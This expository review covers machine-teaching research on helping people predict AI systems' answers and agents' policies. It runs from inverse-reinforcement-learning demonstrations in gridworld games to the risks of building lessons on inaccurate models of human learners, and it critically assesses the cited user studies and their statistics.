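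The trials of Bayesian teaching do not show how large these distortions are. In the X-ray study, the AI was right about 90% of the time, but two of every four examples were errors. Folke and colleagues did not measure how often participants thought the AI was wrong. This would be simple to measure. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses an experiment that used the same three kinds of task as the study by Biswas and colleagues. Before each task, participants said what they would believe after a single right or wrong answer. After each of the AI's answers, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. A teacher could ask the same questions during a lesson with many failures, and tell only half the learners how it chose the examples.

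## Teaching how an AI agent will act

The lessons described so far were about single answers, such as the label for a photograph. An AI agent, such as a delivery robot or a program that edits code, takes a series of actions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. To predict an agent, a person needs to know its policy, the rule that gives its action in every situation it might meet. A teacher can rarely show the whole policy. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) used a simple game in which a taxi delivers a package across a small grid, and even this game had 25,600 possible demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of the agent's actions from start to finish in one setting, which in this game is one layout of the grid.

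### Inferring what the agent values

Many agents use reinforcement learning, in which a reward function gives points for some events and takes points away for others. The agent learns a policy that scores as many points as possible. A person who knew the reward function could predict the agent's route through a grid they had never seen by looking for the one with the highest score.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Engineers often use it to let machines learn from people, but it can also serve as a model of the learner when a person watches an agent and infers what it values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an argument from 2000 that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does. A person who learns the reward function has less to remember, but has to do the agent's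 planning in their head to predict its actions.

The main alternative is imitation, an exemplar model applied to actions. The learner finds the most similar situation they have seen and predicts that the agent will do the same thing, without considering why it did so.

### How a detour narrows the possibilities

Suppose the taxi loses one point for every step and three for every muddy square it enters. The learner knows that both affect the score and that a step loses one point, but doesn't know the penalty for mud, c.

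In the first demonstration, the taxi takes two extra steps to avoid a muddy square. The penalty for driving through the mud is c, and the penalty for the detour is 2. If the taxi always takes the best route, c must be at least 2. But c could also be 10, so the learner may expect the taxi to avoid mud however long the detour is.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses a second demonstration, with a wider patch of mud, to correct that belief. The taxi drives through one muddy square rather than take four extra steps to go round the patch, so c is at most 4.

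The general form of this reasoning compares the route shown with any other route the taxi could have taken:

> w · (μ_shown − μ_other) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, which are the points for each feature, and μ is the number of times each feature occurs on a route. The route shown in the first demonstration has one fewer muddy square and two more steps than the direct route, so the inequality becomes −w_mud + 2 × w_step ≥ 0. Since w_step is −1, w_mud is −2 or lower, which again means that a muddy square takes away at least two points.

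On a chart of two weights, the inequality's boundary is a straight line through the origin, and only the weights on one side of it fit the demonstration. With three or more features, the boundary is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and each side of it is a half-space. Every alternative route adds such a constraint, and only weights that satisfy them all remain possible. For an ideal learner, the teacher therefore faces the same set-cover problem as before, which is to find the fewest demonstrations that together supply all the constraints.

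Demonstrations can't determine the weights completely, because doubling every weight doesn't change any route. This is why the example fixes the weight of a step. But the learner may not need the exact weights. When the choice is between one muddy square and a detour, any c between 2 and 4 gives the same prediction, because a detour on a grid always adds an even number of steps. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* defines the task as finding the demonstration that takes the least effort and leaves the learner with the right policy, even if its weights aren't exact.

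A learner who imitates can still predict the wrong route after seeing both demonstrations. On a grid that looks like the first one, except that a wall has lengthened the detour to four steps, this learner would predict a detour, while a learner who had inferred the penalty for mud would correctly predict that the taxi drives through it.

### Learners who can't tell good routes from the best

A learner who applies the inequality exactly has to notice when a route is even slightly worse than the best one. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) doubted that people can do this. They simulated a self-driving car sharing a three-lane road with one other car, and had 21,216 traffic scenarios to choose from. A single scenario was enough to teach an exact learner the car's weights, because every other set of weights the researchers considered would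 have produced at least a slightly different path.

Their approximate learners allow some mismatch between the path a set of weights predicts and the path shown. One kind keeps the weights if the two paths are close enough. The other multiplies the probability of the weights by e^(−λd), where d is the distance between the paths and λ sets how much distance matters. The researchers measured distance in three ways: by the difference in reward, by the physical gap between the paths, and by whether the paths followed the same strategy, such as merging in front of the other car or behind it.

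The researchers recruited 191 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each participant watched the examples chosen for one of these learners. Then, in each of six new scenarios, they picked the car's path from four options and rated their confidence. The score rewarded confidence in right answers and penalised it in wrong ones.

The best approximate model, which used physical distance with a cut-off, led to better scores than the exact model (p = 0.025). But the researchers chose it because it had scored highest of five, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Its lead over randomly chosen scenarios could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

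People who had seen the car use only one of two strategies, such as merging behind, did worse on tests of the other strategy than people who had seen neither, apparently because they concluded that the car always used the one they had seen. Huang and colleagues therefore required the lesson to include every strategy. With this addition, the model's lesson led to significantly better results than the original random scenarios (p = 0.049), while random scenarios that covered every strategy did not (p = 0.159). This is weak evidence for the learner model, because a significant result for only one of the lessons doesn't establish a difference between them. Everyone in the original random group also saw the same eight scenarios, so the comparison depends partly on that selection. The data support showing both strategies much more clearly.

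### Summaries for people who imitate

The exact and approximate learners both infer rewards. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared lessons built for such learners with lessons built for learners that imitate the agent. It used two agents. One chose treatments for simulated HIV patients based on six blood measurements, and the other moved around a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour was worth a different number of points.

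The researchers recruited 147 people on Mechanical Turk, and each saw one summary of one agent's behaviour. The summary stayed on the screen while they predicted the agent's action in nine new situations. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, alongside the results for simulated learners in the same situations.

| Agent | Summary built for | Simulated imitator | Simulated reward-inferring learner | People |
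|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | imitation | 67 | 33 | 45 |
| HIV treatment | inferring rewards | 33 | 78 | 33 |
| Coloured grid | imitation | 78 | 22 | 38 |
| Coloured grid | inferring rewards | 11 | 100 | 37 |

A summary built for the wrong kind of learning was nearly useless to the simulated learners. People did better with the imitation summary on the HIV task (p < 0.001), where 78% described looking for similar cases and only one person described working out the agent's goal. Layout may explain part of the difference, because one summary showed separate cases and the other showed short sequences.

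On the grid, the choice of summary made no significant difference. 27% of people described inferring rewards and 15% described imitation, while the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only colour mattered. They may have been inferring a goal, as in the learner model, but from position, a feature the model does not include.

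### Informative demonstrations can be hard to follow

The demonstrations that most narrow the range of possible weights are near-ties, in which another route would have been almost as good. They resemble the documents of 60 and 61 pages in the earlier example. In the first of two studies in their 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues tested whether such demonstrations teach people more. They gave 54 people two or three demonstrations in each of three games: the taxi game, one with two goals of different value, and one in which the agent could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. Abstract shapes replaced the mud and other objects so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

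People who saw the most informative demonstrations gave the agent's best route in 61% of tests, compared with 65% after moderately informative ones and 67% after the least informative. The differences were not significant, but the theory predicts the opposite order. People also tended to rate demonstrations that contained more information as less informative.

The same measure predicted well which tests people would find difficult. If only a narrow range of weights leads to a route, a learner needs precise knowledge to predict it. Across both studies, people solved 89% of the easy tests, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones.

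The second study gave 108 people five demonstrations per game, which were ordered from easy to hard, ordered from hard to easy, or all highly informative. Overall scores were nearly identical, but on the hard tests, people who had seen only highly informative demonstrations did better than those who had gone from easy to hard (46% vs. 34%, p = 0.05). People also solved more of the hard tests when consecutive demonstrations looked alike and had little clutter (45%) than when they were dissimilar and cluttered (31%). These visual differences would not matter to a learner who draws every valid conclusion from a demonstration.

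In the 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues considered which alternative routes people have in mind. The standard method changes one of the agent's actions and then has it act optimally from there. This can produce a route that starts to avoid the mud and then drives through it, which is not the best route under any weights in the taxi game. The new method samples weights that the learner might believe at that point, works out the route each would predict, and picks the demonstration that rules out the most alternatives. Showing the taxi drive through mud rather than make a four-step detour is a good choice by this standard, because it surprises anyone who thinks the taxi will take any detour to avoid mud.

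In the trial, which had 216 participants, surprising demonstrations raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048) but lowered them on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002), with no significant overall effect. The drop on easy tests came from a version of the lesson that covered all the features at once, in which people scored 75%. People scored 91% when the lesson first compared mud with steps, then a second feature with steps, and then all three. Surprise may therefore do less harm when each demonstration introduces only one new thing to work out.

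### Testing people during the lesson

All these lessons were fixed in advance. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), the teacher tests learners during the lesson and adapts to their answers. It tracks their beliefs with a particle filter, a collection of guesses about which weights the learner has in mind, each with its own probability. The more a guess contradicts a demonstration, the more its probability falls, though never to zero.

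A wrong answer to a test also changes the probabilities. If a learner sends the taxi through mud when a two-step detour was available, they seem to think that mud loses them less than two points. The program raises the probability of guesses that match this belief and searches for a demonstration that would correct it. If an answer conflicts with nearly all the current guesses, the program can start again with a new collection.

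The researchers analysed results from 204 people in three equal groups. The first group saw only demonstrations. The second also took tests and saw the correct route after each mistake. The third had all of this, plus extra demonstrations and further tests until they answered correctly. The median total of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group. The researchers measured regret, the number of points by which a participant's predicted route fell short of the best one.

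| Lesson | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| With tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| With extra demonstrations and repeated tests as well | 0.24 |

The full lesson reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). Most of the gain came from the skateboard game, the harder of the two tested, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. This is the strongest result for any of the lessons about agents, but its cause is less clear. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others, so practice with corrections may account for much of the benefit. To test the particle filter itself, Lee and colleagues would have needed a group that received the same number of extra demonstrations after mistakes, but chosen at random.

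### Wrong demonstrations for learners to correct

Mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong solution and ask them to find the mistake. Narayan tried this with agents in a May 2025 thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, presenting the most common mistakes from the 2024 trial as routes for learners to correct.

Showing a wrong route adds little for a learner who considers every alternative. Knowing that the taxi would not drive through the mud reveals only that some other route is better, and the correct route alone would teach the learner at least as much. Seeing the wrong route may still help people by showing them which comparison to make.

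Narayan had 39 people learn the taxi and skateboard games from the same demonstrations. At each test during the lesson, one group predicted the agent's route, another predicted it and explained their reasoning, and a third explained what was wrong with an incorrect route and then corrected it. Everyone took a final test right after the lesson, and 30 people returned 24 to 36 hours later for another test.

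The kind of lesson had no significant effect on either test, and none of the study's six hypotheses held. According to the abstract, correcting wrong demonstrations and explaining one's reasoning improve retention, but this was only a nonsignificant trend. The groups taught in these two ways gave slightly more correct routes at the later test than at the first, while the comparison group gave fewer. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, both for correct routes (p = 0.59) and for regret (p = 0.23). Regret fell most in the group that only explained their predictions, and just eight of its 13 members returned. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

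### What people's explanations reveal about how they learn

The explanations may be the more useful result. Two coders sorted 363 explanations into types, and Narayan classified each person by the type they gave most often. Of the 25 people in the two groups that gave explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards, for example by saying that a detour was "not worth it". Only two mostly copied earlier demonstrations. The other eight mainly restated the task, described how confused or confident they felt, or fitted no category.

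Narayan takes this as support for the reward-inferring model. It suggests that many people think about costs and benefits when they predict what an agent will do, but the instructions probably encouraged them to, because participants learned which features mattered before they saw any demonstrations. Lee and colleagues (2021) found a similar preference for reward reasoning in people's comments, and warned that their own tutorials may have prompted it. Reward reasoning appeared in 32% of comments in the study with two or three demonstrations and 68% in the study with five. Some people also changed their approach from one game to the next.

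People who reasoned about rewards did better both in Narayan's study and on the coloured grid. On the grid, they predicted 66% of the agent's actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. Reasoning about rewards may have helped them, but people who have worked out an agent's rewards are also more likely to describe the agent in terms of rewards.

Most importantly, the claim in the learner model is far more precise than any of these comments support. Someone who writes that mud is "not worth it" may have worked out that the penalty for mud equals between two and four steps, or may only have noticed that the taxi usually avoids it. Asking people to predict routes could distinguish these two cases better than asking for written reasons. For example, on the grid where a wall lengthens the detour, people who had inferred the penalty would predict a different route from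 people who were only copying the taxi's usual behavior.

### Why difficult policies stayed difficult

In both the 2021 and 2022 trials, people got fewer than half of the hard tests right, whichever kind of lesson they had. One reason is that a hard test requires the learner to know the weights precisely. Suppose the taxi can cross three muddy squares or take eight extra steps. Crossing would lose it nine points and the detour eight, so it takes the detour. Both earlier demonstrations are consistent with a mud penalty of 2.5 points per square, but a learner who settled on that figure would expect crossing to lose 7.5 points and wrongly predict that the taxi would cross.

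Even people who know the weights still have to find the best route. If each step on a skateboard carried half the penalty of a step on foot, a four-step detour to fetch the skateboard would be worthwhile only when more than eight steps of the journey remained. A person has to count the steps in the detour and in the rest of the journey, then compare totals that are often close.

The taxi's penalty for a muddy square equals its penalty for three steps, and telling people this would be simpler than showing them demonstrations. However, the 2022 paper cites evidence that people understand a policy better when they see demonstrations as well as the numbers. It also argues that numbers alone become hard to use when there are many features, or vague ones such as how aggressively a car drives.

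These trials also made the problem easier than in practice by telling people which features mattered. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people who watched agents learn sometimes thought the agents had goals they didn't have, such as reaching an exit "as safely as possible" when the reward function didn't include safety. Someone who assumes an extra feature like this can misread every later demonstration.

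Teams of agents are harder still to explain, because people must also understand how the agents depend on each other. In a study of 20 people, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that participants answered questions about the agents' coordination better with a summary designed to show it than with side-by-side diagrams of the individual agents.

### Agents built on language models

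Most people who use an agent today use one built on a language model, but no trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used machine teaching to choose demonstrations of such an agent and then tested whether people could predict its actions. Such work is needed. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes new users who based their understanding of an agent on whatever results it happened to produce. Some thought they had to give it one step at a time, while the agent treated the first step as the whole task.

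The methods above don't transfer directly to a coding agent, because it has no short list of features with known weights and two sessions can be similar in many different ways. A teacher could still teach one trade-off at a time. If an agent edits a single file without asking but asks before changing twenty, a few sessions with file counts in between would show roughly where it starts to ask, just as the two detours bounded the penalty for mud.

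The closest recent work lets people compare agents on their own tasks. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) asked 16 users of coding agents for a recording of one of their own sessions, built a simulated version of each user, and had the simulated user repeat part of the session with three different agents. Participants first predicted how they would rank the agents, then read the sessions without knowing which agent was which. Afterwards, 14 of the 16 changed their ranking and 10 changed their first choice. The most common lesson, drawn by 12 participants, was that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough.

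That lesson may hold only for the participants' own sessions. They ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol lower than they had predicted, but when Kim and colleagues ran 58 longer sessions from other users, each of these models scored higher than the smaller model in its family. Participants read at most three turns per agent, which may be too few for the differences to appear.

Fifteen participants agreed that they had learned something new about the agents, but such ratings are a poor guide to whether people can predict what an agent will do. In the 2024 trial of adaptive lessons, people's ratings of their own understanding did not differ between groups, although their regret did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanations of its earlier answers. The explanations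 raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. Kim and colleagues could check for this problem by stopping a new session partway through and asking users what the agent will do next.

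## What happens when the model of the learner is wrong

A teaching set that is optimal for a learner model teaches people well only if the model is accurate enough in several separate ways. Most of the methods described so far depend on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What the data would show if it were false |
|---|---|
| The teacher and the person see the same similarities between cases | People extend an example to cases that the model puts far from it, or don't extend it to cases that the model puts nearby |
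| The teacher's list of hypotheses includes the ones people hold | People keep making the same mistakes, and no hypothesis on the list predicts them |
| The model has the right rule for how people revise their beliefs | People need more or fewer examples than predicted, or the order of the examples matters when the model says it shouldn't |
| One model fits everyone | The same lesson helps some people and harms others |
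| People act on what they have learned | People predict the AI's errors better but go on using it as before |

A test score at the end of a lesson can't show which assumption about the learner was wrong. A false assumption doesn't always spoil the lesson, because the teacher only needs the model to rank lessons correctly. If a model predicts scores of 60% after one lesson and 50% after another, and people actually score 80% and 75%, its predictions are poor but it still ranks the lessons correctly.

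### Similarities that people notice only while learning

*Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars* (Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues, 2019) used an exemplar model to look for the best examples for teaching people to classify rocks. It compared four ways of choosing them. As the model predicted, people classified new rocks better after seeing a wide range of examples of each type than after concentrating on a few.

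Other results differed systematically from the predictions. The researchers suspected the cause was their map of the rocks' features, which appeared to understate how similar rocks of the same type seem to a learner. Correcting for this with only a few extra parameters made the model fit the results of all four conditions much better. But they devised the correction after seeing the results, so the better fit doesn't show that the corrected model would choose better lessons.

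*Training Deep Networks to Construct a Psychological Feature Space* (Sanders and Nosofsky, 2020) explains how a map based on similarity judgments can leave out features that learners use. A program used 198,555 judgments of how similar two rocks looked to arrange 360 photographs, placing rocks that people had judged similar close together. The resulting map had eight dimensions, including lightness and grain size, but it left out the holes in pumice and the shell-shaped fractures in obsidian. People tend to overlook these details when they compare rocks in general, but start to use them when they have to learn which rock is which.

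Suppose an AI fails on contracts with handwritten notes in the margins, and a new contract with such notes is at a distance of 1 from a failure the user remembers and 1.5 from a remembered success. If similarity is e^(−distance), a simple exemplar model gives a 62% chance that the user will predict a failure. But if the lesson makes the user notice the notes, the remembered failure may seem only 0.5 away, which raises the chance to 73%. A teacher that used the original distances would show extra examples of a pattern the user was already learning.

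### Embeddings as a substitute for human similarity

Collecting similarity judgments is expensive, so most programs that choose examples of an AI's behaviour use embeddings from a neural network instead. Sanders and Nosofsky tested how well this works for rocks. They had 125 people learn ten types of rock from 20 photographs, then classify those and 20 new ones. The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers an exemplar model explained with different measures of similarity. ResNet50 is a network trained to recognise everyday objects.

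| Source of the similarities | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78% |
| ResNet50, with its features reweighted to fit judgments of other rocks | 80% |
| ResNet50, with its features reweighted to fit judgments of the same rocks | 86% |
| A network trained to place rocks on the map made from people's judgments | 88% |
| The map made from people's judgments | 90% |
| The same kind of map, plus ratings of five features it had left out | 94% |

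The model left more than twice as much variation unexplained with ResNet50 as with people's own judgments. The network trained on the map did nearly as well as the map, and it can place any number of new photographs. A developer could do the same for an AI's successes and failures by collecting judgments on a sample of cases and training a network to handle the rest. However, the network would also leave out whatever people overlooked when judging the sample.

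ResNet50 is an old network, and the choice of network may matter. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked 24 adults to choose one, two or three pictures to teach someone about an invented species. The researchers then had programs choose pictures using either ResNet50 or a transformer, a more recent type of network. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best transformer program differed from people's choices by 0.066 in how typical the pictures were, compared with 0.095 for the same selection method with ResNet50. The two networks were equally close to people's choices in how varied the pictures were. The study examined how people teach, though, and a network that picks the same examples as a human teacher may still predict poorly what learners conclude from them.

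### When the teacher and the learner have different maps

A lesson can mislead a learner even if every example is correct, because the learner may judge similarity differently than the teacher expects. Suppose the teacher arranges six documents in a row, from A to F, with similar documents close together. The AI is right on A, B and C and wrong on D, E and F. The teacher shows the learner B and E, the middle document of each group. A learner who assumes each remaining document has the same result as the nearest example will be right about all four. But if C and F are swapped in the learner's arrangement, the learner will be wrong about both and right about only A and D.

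Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, tested this with 480 people. Each person saw a grid of either blank squares or stick-figure dinosaurs. A simulated teacher labelled one item from each category, and the person had to work out the categories of the rest. The teacher chose the item closest to the centre of each category on its own copy of the grid. To create a mismatch, the researchers shuffled the items on the teacher's copy. They tested six levels of mismatch, two kinds of item and two arrangements of the categories, with 20 people for each combination.

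People generally did better when the teacher's grid was more like theirs. The evidence is weaker when each category filled one column. Across the six levels, the correlation between grid similarity and accuracy was 0.86 for the dinosaurs (p = 0.027) but 0.59 for the blank squares, which could be due to chance (p = 0.22).

The researchers also estimated how a teacher's mistakes compare with a mismatch in similarity. They estimated that people would learn about as much from a teacher with an alignment score of 0.8 that was wrong about 40% of the items as from a perfectly accurate teacher with a score of 0.3. But no one in the experiment had an inaccurate teacher. The researchers simulated the mistakes afterwards by changing the answer key, so the estimate leaves out any confusion or distrust that wrong labels might cause.

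For lessons about an AI, the developer usually knows which of its answers were right, so the labels are the easier part. The risk is an embedding that places two documents close together because they share vocabulary, for example, when users would compare them by length or layout. Shuffling a grid at random creates a cruder mismatch than this, so the experiment shows that similarity matters but not how much harm a typical embedding does. A developer can check for this mismatch by showing people one example of the AI's behaviour and asking which other cases they expect to turn out the same way. Mac Aodha and colleagues did something similar when they rebuilt their learner model from people's groupings of Chinese characters.

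### Hypotheses that the teacher did not think of

In the column version of the grid experiment, some people filled the grid with repeating patterns, like tiles, instead of copying the nearest example. Better similarities would not have helped the teacher, because its learner model could not represent people who think in patterns.

In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) studied a teacher that knows neither the learner's hypotheses nor how the learner represents the cases. They proved that if this teacher can't interact with the learner, it can do no better than showing random examples. If it can interact, it can efficiently find a teaching set close to the best one.

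Suppose there are 100 cases and a user has the wrong idea about exactly one of them. A teacher that knows which one can correct the mistake with one example. If the teacher doesn't know and must choose 20 examples in advance, it has a 20% chance of including the right case, however it chooses them. If it can first ask the user to predict the AI's result on all 100 cases, it will see the mistake and can correct it with one example.

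Interaction therefore keeps the lesson short, but the user in this example has to make 100 predictions first. An algorithm can make them instantly, whereas Johns and colleagues found that people became bored after about 40 images. The misconceptions that matter most are the easiest to find. If a user is wrong about 20% of cases, ten random questions have an 89% chance of revealing at least one mistake.

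The theory also assumes that the learner never contradicts an example they have seen, which people often do. Later work covers learners who can't arrive at the true rule, where the teacher can only teach the best approximation those learners can reach. *Towards Black-Box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, 2018) describes a teacher that can't fully observe a learning algorithm and gives it exams to estimate what it has learned. The algorithm provably learns faster this way than from ordinary training.

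### Models that fit past lessons

A model of the learner may have the right similarities and hypotheses but still describe learning incorrectly. For example, an exemplar learner remembers individual cases, while a prototype learner remembers only an average for each category. A prototype learner who sees an AI fail on documents of 70, 80 and 90 pages learns the same thing as from three failures at 80 pages, but an exemplar learner learns something different from each set. Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar compared the two models on types of rock in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* and found that the exemplar model fitted better.

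A model that fits past lessons well can still be wrong about new ones. *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning* describes experiments in which an exemplar model predicted well how accurately people classified rocks, including which types they would confuse. Researchers found the systematic errors in the later study, when they used a model of this kind to search for better lessons.

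Choosing the lesson with the highest predicted score also tends to favor lessons that the model overestimates. Suppose ten lessons would all lead to scores of 70%, but the model's predictions are typically off by five points in either direction. The highest of the ten predictions will be about 78% on average, but people taught with that lesson will still score 70%. This gap grows as the program considers more lessons. If a selected lesson falls short of its prediction by much more than random lessons do, the model's errors have probably influenced the selection.

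The last assumption, that people act on what they have learned, clearly failed in the trial where crowd workers ignored their own notes. Such a failure doesn't always change which lesson is best. If people follow half of everything they learn, every lesson loses half its benefit and the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes only if they follow some advice far more than other advice. The 81-page lease removed 12 points of error and the 15-page lease removed 1.5, so people would have to follow the advice from the 15-page lease more than eight times as often as the advice from the 81-page lease before it became the better one to teach.

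### One lesson for different people

Most of the trials described so far gave everyone in a group the same lesson or chose the lessons with the same learner model. In *No Learner Left Behind*, Zhu and colleagues calculated how many examples a teacher needs when different learners all get the same set and every one of them must end up within a fixed distance of the truth.

Suppose an AI transcribes meetings and makes 60 errors per meeting on average. Before the lesson, some users expect as few as 20 errors and others as many as 100. The teacher shows transcripts with their error counts and wants everyone to end up within five of the true average. Each user combines the transcripts with their starting belief, which counts as much as w transcripts. The number of transcripts needed is then

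> n = (spread / (2 × tolerance) − 1) × w

rounded up, with a minimum of one. The spread here is 80 and the tolerance is 5. If w is 1, the teacher needs seven transcripts that average 60 errors. The user who expected 20 ends up at 55, and the user who expected 100 ends up at 65.

The formula doesn't include the number of users, so two people at opposite extremes need as many transcripts as two thousand people spread between those extremes. A single user needs only one transcript if the teacher knows what that user expects.

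The teacher can also divide the users into groups with similar expectations and give each group its own lesson. If the users' expectations cover the whole range, the best division uses groups that each need only one transcript.

| Weight of the starting belief | Transcripts in one lesson for everyone | Total transcripts with separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 transcript | 7 | 4 (one for each of 4 groups) |
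| 4 transcripts | 28 | 7 (one for each of 7 groups) |

Grouping helps most when users are stubborn. Users with similar expectations can share a lesson, which takes fewer transcripts in total than giving every user a separate one.

But the shorter lessons depend much more on the learner model. With a w of 1, the teacher would show the group that expects 20 to 40 errors one transcript with 90 errors, overshooting to bring them close to 60. A user who expected 100 errors and was put in this group by mistake would finish at 95, while the seven-transcript lesson would have brought them to 65. If a developer can't sort users reliably, it is safer to give everyone the longer lesson.

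Sucholutsky and colleagues simulated a related problem. Their teacher knew how each student in a class represented the grid, and chose the examples that would give the best average result. Accuracy was high in a class of one, fell quickly as the class grew, and then levelled off. This agrees with the formula, because larger classes had more varied students, although the students were programs.

Researchers need to report how results vary between people, as well as the average, to find out whether one lesson suits everyone. If half the users gain ten points and the other half lose ten, the average change is zero, the same as for a lesson that has no effect.

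### Trying lessons on simulated learners

A developer who can't test hundreds of lessons on people can test them on programs that learn. *Model Human Learners* (MacLellan, 2025) examines whether such programs can predict which of two lessons will work better for people. The programs look for a procedure that explains a worked example, try it on the next problem and revise it after feedback. MacLellan used them to simulate two experiments that other researchers had run on people.

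In the first study, 79 students practised adding and multiplying fractions. Some did one type of problem at a time, and the others did all the types in a mixed order. MacLellan created a simulated learner for each student with usable data and gave it that student's problems in the same order. The table shows how mixing the problems changed the odds of a correct answer.

| | Students | Simulated learners |
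|---|---|---|
| During practice | half as high | 0.4 times as high |
| On the final test | 2.4 times as high | 7.8 times as high |

The simulation correctly predicted that mixed practice would lower scores at first and raise them later, a pattern that is harder to predict by luck than a simple improvement. But the simulation greatly overstated the benefit on the final test and underestimated how well students would do at the start. The simulated learners knew nothing about fractions, so they all got their first problem wrong, whereas 54% of the students did.

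In the second experiment, 202 people had to discover the rule behind a set of number puzzles. They made fewer errors when only the correct rule produced whole numbers. The original researchers thought this was because whole numbers are easier to work with. The simulated learners made it possible to test this explanation. They showed the same benefit even though they found fractions just as easy, which suggests that the benefit has another cause.

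Both experiments compared quite different kinds of practice. In the study of fake hotel reviews, selected and random examples led to similar scores, and a simulation would have to be much more precise to rank lessons with such similar results. Prior knowledge also matters more when the subject is an AI, because people already have strong expectations of what it can do.

Sen, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching*, used a small neural network as a simulated learner and looked for the best order in which to teach it to read one-syllable English words aloud. They allowed 10,000 practice trials, about as many words as a child would meet in 80 early reading books. There are too many possible sequences to compare, so their program searched for two sets of probabilities, one for how often each word should appear at the start of training and one for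 the end. During training, the probabilities shifted gradually from the first set to the second. The network read new words significantly better after this training than after random sequences or sequences based on how common the words are.

An earlier project, from 2018, searched for sequences of 60 practice items for a network learning to identify chemists' representations of molecules. These sequences were more effective than those designed by human teachers. The reading result, however, comes from a network with 100 hidden units that receives each word as a string of letters. A child who already speaks English can often guess a half-decoded word because it sounds familiar, so the child might need a different sequence.

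A language model could also simulate the user, and would have some of the prior knowledge that MacLellan's programs lacked. But it may make different mistakes than people do. In the experiment by Telle and colleagues, GPT-5-nano almost always misjudged certain numbers, and there is no reason to expect people to misjudge the same ones. Before relying on a simulated user, a developer could test a few very different lessons on both the simulation and real users, and check that the lessons rank in the same order of effectiveness for both.

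Simulated learners are least informative when they share the assumptions the teacher used to choose the lesson, as they did with the summaries of agents' behaviour that suited simulated learners much better than people. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* warns of a similar problem in image labelling. One system learned from sequences of corrections that were supposed to be human-like, but a program had generated them from known errors. A system that imitates such sequences well may still be a poor model of people.

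A better test evaluates each lesson under several learner models that disagree, and picks the lesson with the best worst-case result. In the line-sorting experiment by Patil and colleagues, for example, one version of the exemplar model predicted that lines clumped near the boundary would teach as well as any other lesson, while the other version predicted they would be the worst of the four. A developer who didn't know which version was right could have used this test to reject the clumped lines, the lesson that people did worst with in the experiment.
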